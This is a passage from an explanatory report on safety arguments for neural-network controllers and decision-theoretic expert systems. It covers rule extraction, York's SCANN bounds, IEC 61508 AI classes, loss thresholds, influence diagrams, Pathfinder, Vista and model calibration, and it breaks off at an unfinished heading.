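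Engineers can also check that the derivatives change smoothly as the aircraft moves from one region to the next. In the table, the ranges for cmdc almost touch, which is reassuring. The ranges for cma meet, but cma could still jump from 0.346, at the bottom of the first range, to 0.478, at the top of the second. An engineer who could not accept a jump of 0.132 would have to test the network itself along that boundary.

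In all three rules, cmds and cmq are exactly 0, which even a casual reader can notice and question. There may be a good reason for this, or the network may have learned nothing about them. A reader would spot the zeros far more quickly in the rules than in a table of weights.

Darrah and colleagues describe these checks as ways to use the rules, but do not report finding a fault in the F-15 network this way. They also suggest giving the rules to a model checker, a program that tests every state a model can reach. The result would apply to the rules, and to the network only as far as the rules match it.

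### What a safety case for a network has to show

Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin at the University of York first asked what a convincing argument that a neural network is safe would have to contain, and then looked for a kind of network that could satisfy it. Engineers present this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Without one, companies had mostly restricted neural networks to giving advice.

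Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), distinguish arguments about the process from arguments about the product. "We followed an approved procedure" is a process argument, and it is compatible with a dangerous result. "This controller cannot shut the valve while the pressure is high" is a product argument. They wanted mainly the second kind, and proposed four criteria:

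1. The network correctly performs the function it is meant to perform, or a defined part of it.
2. Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that learning something new does not spoil an output that was previously right.
3. It tolerates faults in its inputs.
4. It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the inputs.

For the vessel with the cooling pump, the first criterion requires the alarm to be on when the temperature is 65 degrees and rising. The second requires the alarm to stay on in that state after the network has learned from new records collected over a winter. The third concerns a broken sensor that reports 900 degrees. The fourth requires that the network never stop the pump while the vessel is overheating, even if the sensor is broken.

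Testing a network from the outside can help with the fourth criterion, for example by showing that a limiter on the output works. Kurd and Kelly argue that such testing is not enough for the first criterion, because it shows a network's overall error rate but not which function the network has learned. They therefore prefer decompositional extraction to black-box methods such as TREPAN.

In a later version, the York researchers changed "correctly" to "safely" in the first criterion. Safety is easier to defend than correctness because people use a network when they cannot write down the whole function they want, so they have nothing complete to compare it with. But they may be able to list the dangerous outputs and show that the part of the function the network has learned does not produce them.

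The argument has a weak point at the top, where it defines "acceptably safe" as satisfying the criteria. The whole argument therefore depends on the list of criteria being complete. The York researchers checked the list against types of failure, including sudden jumps in the output, slow responses and a network that grows until it runs out of memory. This check makes the list more credible, but it covers only failures that somebody has thought of.

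### A lifecycle shaped like a W

The York team chose a hybrid of the KBANN type so that they could see inside the network. They placed hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, at several points in the hybrid's cycle of inserting rules, training the network and extracting rules. In a diagram, the process forms a W, going from rules at the top down to network training and back up to rules, twice.

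Experts first write down what they know as rules, and engineers analyse these rules before there is a network. For each plant rule, the engineers ask what would happen if it fired late, fired without reason or did not fire at all. If rule 4 does not fire, the standby pump does not start and the vessel continues to heat up. This makes the rule critical, so the engineers might collect extra training examples of low flow or add another rule to prevent the hazard.

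The first round of training may change both the weights and the structure of the network, adding units for new rules. Between training runs, the engineers extract the rules and look for new hazards. They can correct a rule by hand or steer the network with additional examples.

Once this round is finished, the engineers consider how each rule might change. Rule 2, for example, detects overheating above 60 degrees if the temperature is rising. If learning removed the condition "rising", the plant would have more false alarms but no additional missed alarms. If learning reversed the condition to "falling", the alarm could stay off while the vessel heated up from 60 to 70 degrees. The engineers would permit the first change, forbid the second, and build that restriction into the network.

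The second round of training adjusts the rules only within these bounds and cannot change the structure. It can therefore continue after the system enters service. The safety argument is meant to cover every set of rules the network is allowed to learn, so it does not depend on knowing which rules the network has learned at a given moment.

That is an attractive idea, but the analysis is difficult. If learning can keep, remove or reverse each condition, a set of 20 conditions has 3²⁰ possible versions, or about 3.5 billion. Engineers therefore have to argue about types of change instead of individual rule sets, and two changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. In the plant, it might be acceptable to raise the limit in rule 1 or to weaken rule 2, which catches fast rises, but not to do both.

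### Fuzzy rules for a gas turbine

True-or-false rules are too coarse for an engine controller, whose outputs must vary smoothly. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), Kurd and Kelly describe a network of fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "the speed is high" can be partly true. Like the F-15's network, a self-organising map arranges its units across the space of inputs. In the fuzzy version, each unit represents a rule that people can read, and several rules can contribute to one output.

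A typical fuzzy system combines its rules by a weighted average. If rule i is true to degree μᵢ and recommends the output yᵢ, then

y = (μ₁y₁ + μ₂y₂ + … + μₙyₙ) / (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ)

Suppose one rule gives a fuel flow of 0.4 kg per second at medium speed and another gives 0.8 kg per second at high speed. If the current speed is medium to degree 0.25 and high to degree 0.75, the output is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7 kg per second.

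Limits on what each rule can recommend therefore also limit the output. If learning can move the first recommendation only between 0.3 and 0.5, and the second only between 0.7 and 0.9, the flow at this speed must stay between 0.6 and 0.8 whatever data the network learns from, provided the definitions of "medium" and "high" stay fixed. If learning can change those definitions too, the flow is only guaranteed to stay between 0.3 and 0.9. At least one rule must also be true to some degree at every speed, because otherwise the formula would divide by zero and the controller would have no output. Engineers can check both conditions by reading the rules.

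Kurd and Kelly call the constrained version a safety critical artificial neural network, or SCANN. They derive the constraints from hazard analysis and argue that a SCANN could keep learning in roles where failure would be very serious.

Kurd and Kelly had already applied the design to a jet engine. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005) worked through the lifecycle for a controller that adapts as the engine wears, and found it more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. The main hazard in such an engine is surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cut the thrust or destroy the engine. Engineers keep a safety margin between the engine's operating point and the conditions in which surge begins.

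The performance results came from a computer model of an engine and a simulation tool. They are evidence that a controller with bounds can still learn something useful. The study argued that such a controller could pass certification and illustrated the argument, but did not put it to a regulator. It also did not test whether the engine model and hazard analysis had missed anything a real engine would do.

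Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe a serious limit of these bounds in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* (2009). The bounds suit only one set of operating conditions. A surge margin of 6.6% may be sensible in normal flight, but if the aircraft is about to hit something, the pilot needs maximum thrust and a margin of 1% may be safer. Keeping the larger margin to protect the engine could then contribute to the loss of the aircraft.

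The other limit is that, according to Kurd and colleagues, safety engineers cannot realistically work out the bounds for controllers with several inputs. A controller that divides one input into five fuzzy categories needs five rules, but four such inputs give 625 combinations. Several adaptive controllers in one engine also affect each other, so engineers cannot analyse them separately.

Kurd and colleagues propose recalculating the safety objectives during operation, using an accurate model of the engine to predict the effect of each possible change and reject the dangerous ones. The safety argument would depend on that model being right and running fast enough in an emergency. They present this as a framework and write that much work remains.

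The problem remained unsolved for a long time. In a thesis on adaptive controllers that use fuzzy rules, Timberley (2015) tried to reduce the work of keeping a safety argument up to date, but found no clear certification guidelines for adaptive systems. In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) reported that specialists considered it impossible, with the methods of the time, to prove neural networks acceptably safe in critical uses.

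### From safe rules to a safe network

Suppose that engineers have checked every extracted rule and found no hazard. To conclude that the network is safe, they also need to know that it does what the rules describe. If the network does something unsafe, either the rules would have done the same or the two disagree, so

share of cases where the network is unsafe ≤ share where the rules are unsafe + share where the two disagree

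If the extracted rules are perfectly safe and agree with the network in 82% of cases (82% fidelity), the network could still be unsafe in up to 18% of cases, which is too high a limit for any safety case to use.

Even high fidelity may not be enough to show that a network is safe. If 2,995 tests without a disagreement have ruled out a rate of 1 in 1,000, a controller that makes a decision every second could still depart from its rules almost 3.6 times an hour. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety-related systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). Even the lowest, SIL 1, permits at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for a function that operates continuously. Most disagreements would be harmless, but the engineers would have to show that no more than 1 in 360,000 was dangerous.

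For numerical outputs, engineers can allow a margin between the network and the rules. For example, if their temperature settings never differ by more than 5 degrees, and the rules never exceed 95, the network never exceeds 100. The 5-degree limit must be proved for every possible input, because the largest difference seen in tests isn't enough.

Even without a proof, extracted rules are useful for finding faults. For example, a rule might turn the plant's alarm off above 70 degrees when the flow is low. An engineer can test the network on exactly that case. If the alarm stays off, the network has a real fault, however poor the fidelity of the other rules. If the alarm comes on, the rule was wrong, and the check took only a few seconds. The F-15 rules are most useful for this kind of check. High fidelity is needed to conclude that the network has no faults because its rules appear to have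 none.

The York design partly avoids this problem because each unit in its fuzzy network is already a rule. Extraction only requires reading out those rules, and any remaining doubt concerns the hazard analysis and the program code. The argument is weaker for KBANN, because training can leave units at intermediate values or change what they represent.

Engineers can also run the extracted rules in place of the network. Safety then no longer depends on how closely the rules match the network, and the safety case only has to address the rules, including situations that no rule covers. Another option is to keep the network and add a separate monitor, sometimes called a safety bag, that blocks unsafe outputs. The network then doesn't need to match any rules either, provided that the monitor is correct.

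Learning in operation makes matters worse for any argument that depends on a match. Suppose a neuron's point is at Mach 0.75, its rule covers Mach 0.74 to 0.77, and the aircraft then flies steadily at Mach 0.80 with no other neuron closer. With ε = 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance. After ten updates the point is at

0.80 − 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.783

which is outside the range in its own rule. If the network updates ten times a second, the rule is out of date after one second.

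Darrah and colleagues acknowledge that rules extracted from an adaptive network describe it at one moment, and suggest extracting them repeatedly to track how it changes. This would help engineers understand after a flight what the network had learned, but nobody could review new rules quickly enough to protect the pilot during the flight. The safety argument for an adaptive network therefore has to cover the changes in advance, as the York bounds were meant to do.

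### What the standards permit

Under IEC 61508, developers identify hazards, assess the risks and assign a SIL to each safety function. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that they must then limit the probability of random hardware faults and use suitable methods to avoid systematic errors, such as design mistakes.

Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. Developers usually support a SIL for software by applying increasingly rigorous techniques, instead of measuring a failure rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that these techniques are not enough for machine learning, because the design of a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A team can write correct training code and still get a network that ignores low flow. The York researchers wanted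 to fill this gap with product arguments, and reading a network's rules is one way to see what it has learned.

The software part of the standard's second edition, published in 2010, applies to any software in a safety-related system (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2010). According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, this edition lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, but a developer who uses AI anyway has to justify the decision.

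Railways illustrate the gap between safety requirements and the accuracy of typical AI models. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking that keeps trains apart is a SIL 4 function and door control is SIL 3. SIL 4 corresponds to about one failure in 100,000 years, while developers of AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. These figures measure different things, since many errors are harmless, but a model that made one decision a minute with 99% accuracy would still be wrong about 14 times a day. The paper concludes that railways do not currently use AI for such functions.

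A third edition is close. IEC (2026) closed the vote on its general part on 13 November 2026 and still listed it as in development. IEC registered the final draft of the software part for approval on 1 June. The scope of the new edition mentions artificial intelligence and divides it into software technology classes. Class I covers technology that developers can build and check under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods would be sufficient for class III.

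In *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, published by BSI, the British standards body, the draft scope of the general part includes class I, and class II if developers meet the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it notes only that SILs can apply to the hardware. The draft scope of the software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is garbled and appears to include all three classes without the condition on class II. The final texts may differ.

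ISO/IEC TS 22440 builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment protected by conventional safety functions, and as a tool for developing safety functions (ISO/IEC, 2024). The report describes methods and risks, whereas the specification will contain requirements, according to the project description from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC reports that the committee vote on the part with worked examples closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development. IEC may therefore publish its new edition before TS 22440, which class II depends on, is ready.

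The hydrogen framework shows how engineers work in the meantime. They first assign the AI to one of six usage levels. At A1, AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At D, it plays no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two. The framework predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a confined space and shows operators the result. Its designers chose level D, left the emergency shutdown to a conventional system, and provided a non-AI backup for the learned component. They note that a model at this level may continue to learn in operation. The separation protects the shutdown system, but an operator who trusts a wrong prediction could still enter an area containing hydrogen.

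Other industries have their own guidance. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the existing standards to machine learning and shifts attention from program code to data and tools. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that it assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been translated into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has considered three application levels for machine learning. The EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component, so a program can need the same kind of evidence as a guard or an emergency stop.

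The scopes of these IEC and ISO/IEC documents do not mention rule extraction. A fixed set of extracted rules that runs without its network is ordinary software, and a developer could probably argue that it belongs in class I. A network that remains in control would probably need the additional methods of class II, however readable its extracted rules, though the rules could form part of the evidence. The F-15's adaptive network would be the hardest to justify, because it learned while helping to control the aircraft and so lacked the separation that makes continued learning acceptable at level D.

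## Choosing actions with probabilities and losses

If a pump has a 3% chance of failing, a rule that gives only the most likely state will output "no failure", which is correct 97% of the time. Whether it is sensible to keep the pump running depends on how much harm would result from running a pump that fails, compared with stopping one that would not have failed.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that a needless shutdown costs 1 unit, a missed failure costs 200, and shutting down in time prevents the loss completely. If the probability of failure is p, then

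expected cost of carrying on = 200p

expected cost of shutting down = 1 − p

Shutting down has the lower expected loss when 200p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/201 (about 0.5%). When p is 3%, the expected loss is 6 units for carrying on and 0.97 for shutting down. If the plant were shut down only once failure was the most likely state, it would still be running when p was 49%, with an expected loss of 98 units.

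In general, the threshold is

cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed failure)

If the shutdown prevents only 60% of the loss, a failure still costs 80 units after a shutdown, and the threshold rises to 1/121, or about 0.8%. The decision therefore requires estimates of both the pump's condition and how much loss the shutdown will prevent.

The same calculation works for more than two actions. If the operator in the original example can also reduce the load, which adds a loss of 0.2 units but halves the loss from a failure, the best choice is to carry on when the probability of failure is below 0.2%, reduce the load when it is between 0.2% and about 0.8%, and shut down when it is higher. The operator cannot follow this policy if the program reports only "failure" or "no failure".

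### The case for decision theory in expert systems

*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) proposed building expert systems on this kind of calculation, and a later version of the paper, *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991), developed the argument. An analyst asks an expert how likely each event is and how good or bad each outcome would be, rather than which action is best. The answers are then combined using decision theory. The aim is to improve on human judgment rather than copy it, since psychologists have found that people make consistent errors when reasoning about uncertain events.

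One of their criticisms of rule-based systems concerns prior probabilities, which describe how common each condition is before anyone looks at the evidence. MYCIN's certainty factors left these out, so the program in effect treated all infections as equally common. But some diseases are many thousands of times as common as others. Mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease can look alike in a lymph node, and a pathologist who ignores how much rarer Hodgkin's disease is will diagnose it too often.

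Another criticism concerns the direction of rules. A diagnostic rule runs from a symptom to a cause, but experts often find it easier to judge how likely a cause is to produce a symptom. That judgment also stays valid in more situations, because it does not depend on how common the other possible causes are. Bayes's theorem reverses the direction:

P(cause | symptom) = P(symptom | cause) × P(cause) / P(symptom)

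Suppose a tank has a 1% chance of leaking and two pressure sensors, each of which independently gives a wrong reading 2% of the time. If the first sensor reads low, the probability of a leak rises to about 33%. If the second also reads low, it rises to 96%. If the second reads normal, it drops back to 1%, because a faulty first sensor is now much more likely than a leak. A rule base would need a separate rule for each combination of readings, whereas Bayes's theorem gives all these probabilities from the same three facts about the tank and its sensors.

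### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram shows a decision problem as a network of nodes and arrows. Ovals represent uncertain events, rectangles represent decisions, and a diamond represents the value of the outcome. A double oval represents a quantity that follows exactly from others, such as a total cost. An arrow into an uncertain event means that its probabilities may depend on the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision means that the person deciding will already know the outcome of the earlier node.

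Henrion and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain who may need heart surgery. The doctor must decide whether to order an angiogram, which shows how badly the arteries are blocked, and whether to operate. In the diagram, arrows run from chest pain and the test result to the surgery decision, because the doctor will know both when making it. No arrow runs to that decision from the arterial disease itself, which the doctor can only infer. The value of the outcome depends on years of life, quality of life and cost. A diagram that contains only uncertain events is called a belief network or Bayesian network.

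Henrion and Cooley built two systems for diagnosing and treating diseased apple trees. The rule-based system recommended fungicide whenever it found enough evidence of a fungal infection. The other system, an influence diagram, also included the cost of the fungicide, the value of a healthy tree and the possibility of some other root disorder. The influence diagram took somewhat more effort to build but covered more kinds of cases.

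In one case, the diagram showed that the fungicide was barely worth using, which contradicted the expert. Henrion and Cooley went through the analysis with him, which gave them specific numbers to argue about, and he concluded that his intuition had been wrong. The builders of a rule-based system would have adjusted the system until it agreed with him. This is a single anecdote, and a disagreement could equally have exposed a mistake in the diagram.

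### When another test is worth its cost

The value of information is the amount by which a new piece of evidence would improve the expected result of a decision. In the pump example, the operator would shut down at 3%, at an expected cost of 0.97. Suppose that a vibration test detects 90% of failing pumps and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. After a normal result, the probability of failure is 0.34%, which is below the threshold, so the operator can carry on. The expected cost is then

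0.03 × 0.1 × 200 + 0.97 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.697

The test is therefore worth 0.97 − 0.697 = 0.273 units, and the operator should skip it if running it would add more than that to the expected loss. If the test detected only 80% of failing pumps, a normal result would leave a 0.68% chance of failure. The operator would then shut down whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing, although it would still provide evidence about the pump.

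Sensitivity analysis measures how far each number in the model could change before the best decision changed. At a 3% chance of failure, shutting down remains the better choice as long as the loss from a missed failure is more than about 32 units. Engineers therefore do not need to agree on whether that loss is 150 or 250 units.

Kalagnanam and Henrion tested a related method on motorcycle engines. To minimize the cost of finding a fault, a mechanic should next test the component with the lowest ratio of testing cost, such as time, to probability of being faulty. If the fuel line takes 10 minutes to check and has a 20% chance of being the cause, its ratio is 50. A spark plug that takes 2 minutes and has a 10% chance has a ratio of 20, so the mechanic should check it first. Henrion and colleagues report that in a simulation using expert mechanics' estimates of costs and probabilities, this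 method did about 20% better than the order the mechanics recommended. The advantage remained even with large errors in the estimates.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder helped pathologists diagnose more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes from what they saw under a microscope. It calculated a probability for each disease and suggested which feature to look for next, based on the value of that information. The first version treated the features as independent of each other once the disease was known. The second used a belief network to represent dependencies between features. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two versions on 53 cases.

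Measuring the harm from a wrong diagnosis required a common scale for outcomes ranging from two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics to an untreated cancer. Nathwani, who was also the expert behind Pathfinder, imagined having each disease and receiving each wrong diagnosis. He then considered a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and gave the highest risk of death he would accept to take it. He measured this risk in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. For each case, the loss was the difference in expected utility between the best diagnosis according to Nathwani's own probabilities and the best one according to Pathfinder's.

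| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the system | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert had to supply | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Average rating by the expert (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses matching the expert's best choice | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss per case (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |

The second version was only six percentage points more accurate by the usual measure. But its average loss was about 21 times smaller, because its three mismatches were much less harmful on average than the first version's six. Nathwani was willing to pay $20 to avoid one micromort, so the improvement was worth about $6,000 per case to a patient with the same preferences. At that rate, three cases would recover the cost of the 40 extra hours of work on the second version.

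A few cases account for the entire difference in loss, and a statistical test gave an 8% chance of a difference at least this large arising by luck. The second version also had other advantages, because by then Nathwani had learned more about some features and had a better method for estimating probabilities.

A more serious limitation is that Nathwani set the standard for a correct diagnosis by reading the same list of features that another pathologist had entered into Pathfinder. The study therefore shows that Pathfinder reasoned much as its own expert did from the same description, but not that its diagnoses were right. In an earlier experiment that used the true disease as the standard, the non-specialist's errors in recognising features hid the difference between the two versions. A hybrid in which a neural network supplies the features could have the same problem.

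*Introduction to This Special Issue* (Haddawy, 1999) cites a 1997 study in which pathologists made significantly more correct diagnoses with Pathfinder's lymph-node model than without it. Several hundred copies of the commercial version, Intellipath, were in use by 1999.

### Vista at NASA Mission Control

A false alarm can be at least as harmful as a missed diagnosis. When a Space Shuttle engine seemed to fail during a manoeuvre, continuing to fire it could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping it too early could leave the Shuttle without the speed it needed and force the crew to ditch in the ocean. Flight controllers in Houston had to decide quickly, using a screen crowded with numbers.

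The Vista project, which began in 1991, built software to help flight controllers. A belief network calculated the probability of each fault from live data, allowing for the possibility that the sensors themselves had failed. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues explain in *Vista Goes Online* how a separate utility model then scored four actions: continue, stop, or switch to one of two backup configurations. To score an action, the model multiplied each fault's probability by the value of taking that action if the fault was present, then added the results. The values changed with the context, such as whether the manoeuvre was critical. They came from surveys of the flight controllers and reflected what experienced controllers felt was the right response, rather than a detailed calculation of consequences.

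The first prototype also ranked the faults in two lists, one by probability and the other by probability multiplied by the cost of delay (*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues). For example, a fault with a 60% probability and a delay cost of 5 units per minute ranks above one with a 10% probability and a delay cost of 50 on the first list, but below it on the second.

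Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, used the value of information to decide what a screen should show. The computer already has all the sensor readings, but a person needs time to read each one displayed. They define the net value of showing a reading as the improvement in the expected result of the controller's decision, after allowing for this delay. In an emergency, it can therefore be better to hide accurate data if reading it would delay the decision too long.

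Vista went into service in 1993, and NASA used it for several years. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no measurements of whether it improved their decisions. Controllers could set the display to freeze once the probability of a fault passed a chosen level, because some faults first produce a clear pattern and then change to resemble something else. Freezing the display preserves a correct early diagnosis, but it can mislead controllers if that diagnosis is wrong, because later evidence can't correct it.

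### What readable structure contributes

An influence diagram keeps probabilities and losses separate, so an engineer can change one number without changing the others. For example, the engineer can halve the failure probability after fitting a more reliable pump, or raise the loss from a leak when the plant starts handling a more poisonous chemical.

Structure also reduces the number of values that people have to supply. Twenty yes-no variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. But if each variable depends directly on at most three others, its table needs at most 2³ = 8 probabilities, and all 20 tables need at most 160. An engineer can review 160 numbers and check each missing arrow, which means that two variables are assumed not to affect each other directly.

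A variable with ten possible causes still needs a table covering 1,024 combinations. A noisy-OR model replaces the table with ten numbers by assuming that each cause can produce the effect by itself with some probability, independently of the others. It combines the causes with the formula that MYCIN used for certainty factors, but independence is often more plausible for separate causes of one event than for overlapping rules.

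Engineers at SRI International and the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had written a system for diagnosing electric generators as rules with certainty factors. The rules were awkward, so the engineers, who had no experience with probability models, converted the system to a belief network with about 1,000 nodes and 1,300 links, most of them noisy-ORs. Henrion and colleagues report that the engineers found the network a far more natural way to express what the experts knew about causes.

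### DTProbLog: a decision problem as a short program

A programming language called DTProbLog combines if-then rules with probabilities, choices and rewards. Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues (2010), in *DTProbLog*, introduced it along with exact and approximate methods for finding the best set of choices. ProbLog's *Umbrella* tutorial has a small example:

- There is a 30% chance of rain and, independently, a 50% chance of wind.
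- The program must decide whether to take an umbrella, a raincoat, both or neither.
- An umbrella breaks if there is both rain and wind.
- A person stays dry if there is no rain, or with a raincoat, or with an umbrella that does not break.
- Staying dry is worth 60 units. Taking an umbrella costs 2, taking a raincoat costs 20, and a broken umbrella costs 40.

The expected reward for each choice is easy to check by hand:

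| Choice | Chance of staying dry | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 42 |
| Umbrella | 85% | 43 |
| Raincoat | 100% | 40 |
| Both | 100% | 32 |

The umbrella is the best choice by only one unit. If the chance of wind rose above about 53%, taking nothing would be better, and if the raincoat's loss were 15 instead of 20, the raincoat would be the best choice. Either change means editing one number, and the rules about what keeps people dry stay the same.

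### SPUDD: merging situations that have the same value

The umbrella problem has four combinations of weather, but an industrial policy may have to cover millions of states, many of which usually have the same value. Suppose a plant has three pumps, and the failure of any of them has the same consequences, which depend on a long list of other conditions. A decision tree checks each pump in turn and needs a separate copy of the list after each failure branch. In a decision diagram, all three failure branches lead to a single shared copy.

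To build such a diagram, a program starts with a tree in which the questions come in the same order on every path. It merges identical parts and deletes any question whose two answers lead to the same place. For a given order of questions, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so engineers can compare diagrams to tell whether two versions of a policy are identical.

*SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) used these diagrams to solve Markov decision processes. Its main test was a factory that had to shape, paint and connect two parts. The largest version had 63.7 million states, or 268 million after the researchers converted every variable to yes-no form. Solving it exactly took about four hours, and the diagram of its values contained 7,431 questions and 238 different values. On the next-largest version, a decision tree needed 41 times as many questions as the diagram.

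The savings disappear if every state has a different value. Hoey and colleagues built such a problem with 12 variables, and SPUDD took almost ten times as long as a method that listed all the states. A bad order of questions can also make a diagram exponentially larger. A person cannot read a diagram with 7,431 questions from start to finish. Its advantage for safety is that a program can check it without going through millions of states one by one.

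### Probabilities from a neural network

The probabilities in these models can come from experts or from data. In ProbLog, the language DTProbLog is based on, a programmer can set a probability by hand or have the system learn it from examples. A hybrid can instead use the output of a neural network. For example, a network might estimate from a vibration signal that a bearing has a 3% chance of being worn, and a decision model would combine this estimate with the temperature and the losses.

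This method works only if the network is calibrated, meaning that among all the cases to which it gives a probability q, the event happens in a share q. An output between 0 and 1 is not automatically calibrated. Suppose that a network gives each of 10,000 pumps a 0.4% chance of failing, but 2% of them actually fail. The plant keeps them all running, because 0.4% is below the threshold, and loses 40,000 units from 200 failures at 200 units each. Shutting them all down would have lost only 9,800 units. Measuring accuracy does not show whether a network is calibrated. In this example, the network would be 98% accurate if it reported "no failure" for every pump.

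A common cause of poor calibration is a training set that contains too many examples of a rare event. The training set for Gallant's lemonade network included hydrogen faults 20 times as often as their frequency warranted. If a network learns accurate probabilities from such a set, its odds for the fault will be 20 times too high. Engineers can correct this by dividing the odds by 20, so an output of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 20, or about 4.8%. For other errors, they can fit a curve that converts the network's outputs into the frequencies observed in new cases.

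Calibration matters most near the threshold. A network may be well calibrated on average but wrong by a factor of four around 0.5%, where the decision changes. Engineers need about 600 independent cases without a failure, by the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the failure rate among the pumps they leave running is below 0.5%. They also have to repeat this check when conditions change, since a network calibrated on old pumps may be wrong about new ones.

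A perfectly calibrated network may still not be useful. If 2% of all pumps fail, a network that outputs 2% for every pump is calibrated, but its outputs don't distinguish the pumps that will fail from the rest.

### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients hospitals could safely treat at home. A program trained on patient records learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had done better than average because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care.

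A neural network was the most accurate model in the original project. Given a random patient who had died and a random patient who had survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the one who had died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients, because they could read the asthma rule and reject it but could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

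The rule predicted deaths well but was a terrible basis for choosing treatment. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. The records will show a death rate of 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the rest. A calibrated model will predict a 5% risk for the next asthma patient, which is correct as long as doctors continue to provide intensive care. If the hospital uses that prediction to send the patient home, the risk rises to 20%.

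The decision requires the probability of death given the patient's condition and the treatment:

P(death | asthma, intensive care) = 5%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%

An influence diagram for this decision has an arrow from treatment to outcome, so somebody has to supply the probability of each outcome under both intensive care and home treatment. The records may not contain the probabilities for home treatment. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, no algorithm can learn from those records alone what would have happened at home. If some did go home, their doctors probably chose the mildest cases, so a simple comparison would make home treatment look too safe. To estimate the risk at home, a hospital would need medical knowledge from outside the data or a randomised trial, which would be unethical here.

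The same mistake can occur in a plant. Suppose that engineers always slow down a pump when its bearing gets noisy, so noisy pumps rarely fail. A network trained on the records will learn to associate noise with a low risk of failure. If the plant uses the network to decide which pumps to slow down, it will run the worst ones at full speed. Recording each intervention along with the sensor readings would at least show that the noisy pumps had been running slowly.

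### Can a computer finish the calculation?

The first objection to decision theory in expert systems was that the calculations were impossibly large. This has some basis, since exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every network. Henrion and colleagues reply that many real networks are much easier than the worst case. For example, the HUGIN program could diagnose in under five seconds using MUNIN, a network of about 1,000 nodes for nerve and muscle disorders.

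For larger networks, some approximate methods can stop at any time and return their best answer so far. One method generates random scenarios and counts how often an event occurs, which works better for common events than for rare ones. With 1,000 scenarios, an estimate of 0.5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, too large to tell whether the true value is above or below the threshold. With 100,000 scenarios, the standard error drops to 0.02 points.

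Researchers have also made decision problems easier to solve. In *APRICODD*, St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier modified SPUDD to find nearly optimal policies with much less time and memory. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) extends DTProbLog's approach to another form of logic programming, with a method that is significantly faster than listing every possible solution.

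A controller that must respond within a fixed time can compute its policy in advance or combine methods. Haddawy describes Lockheed Martin's design for an unmanned underwater vehicle, which used rules for immediate responses and a Bayesian network to choose what to do about unexpected events.

### Whose losses count?

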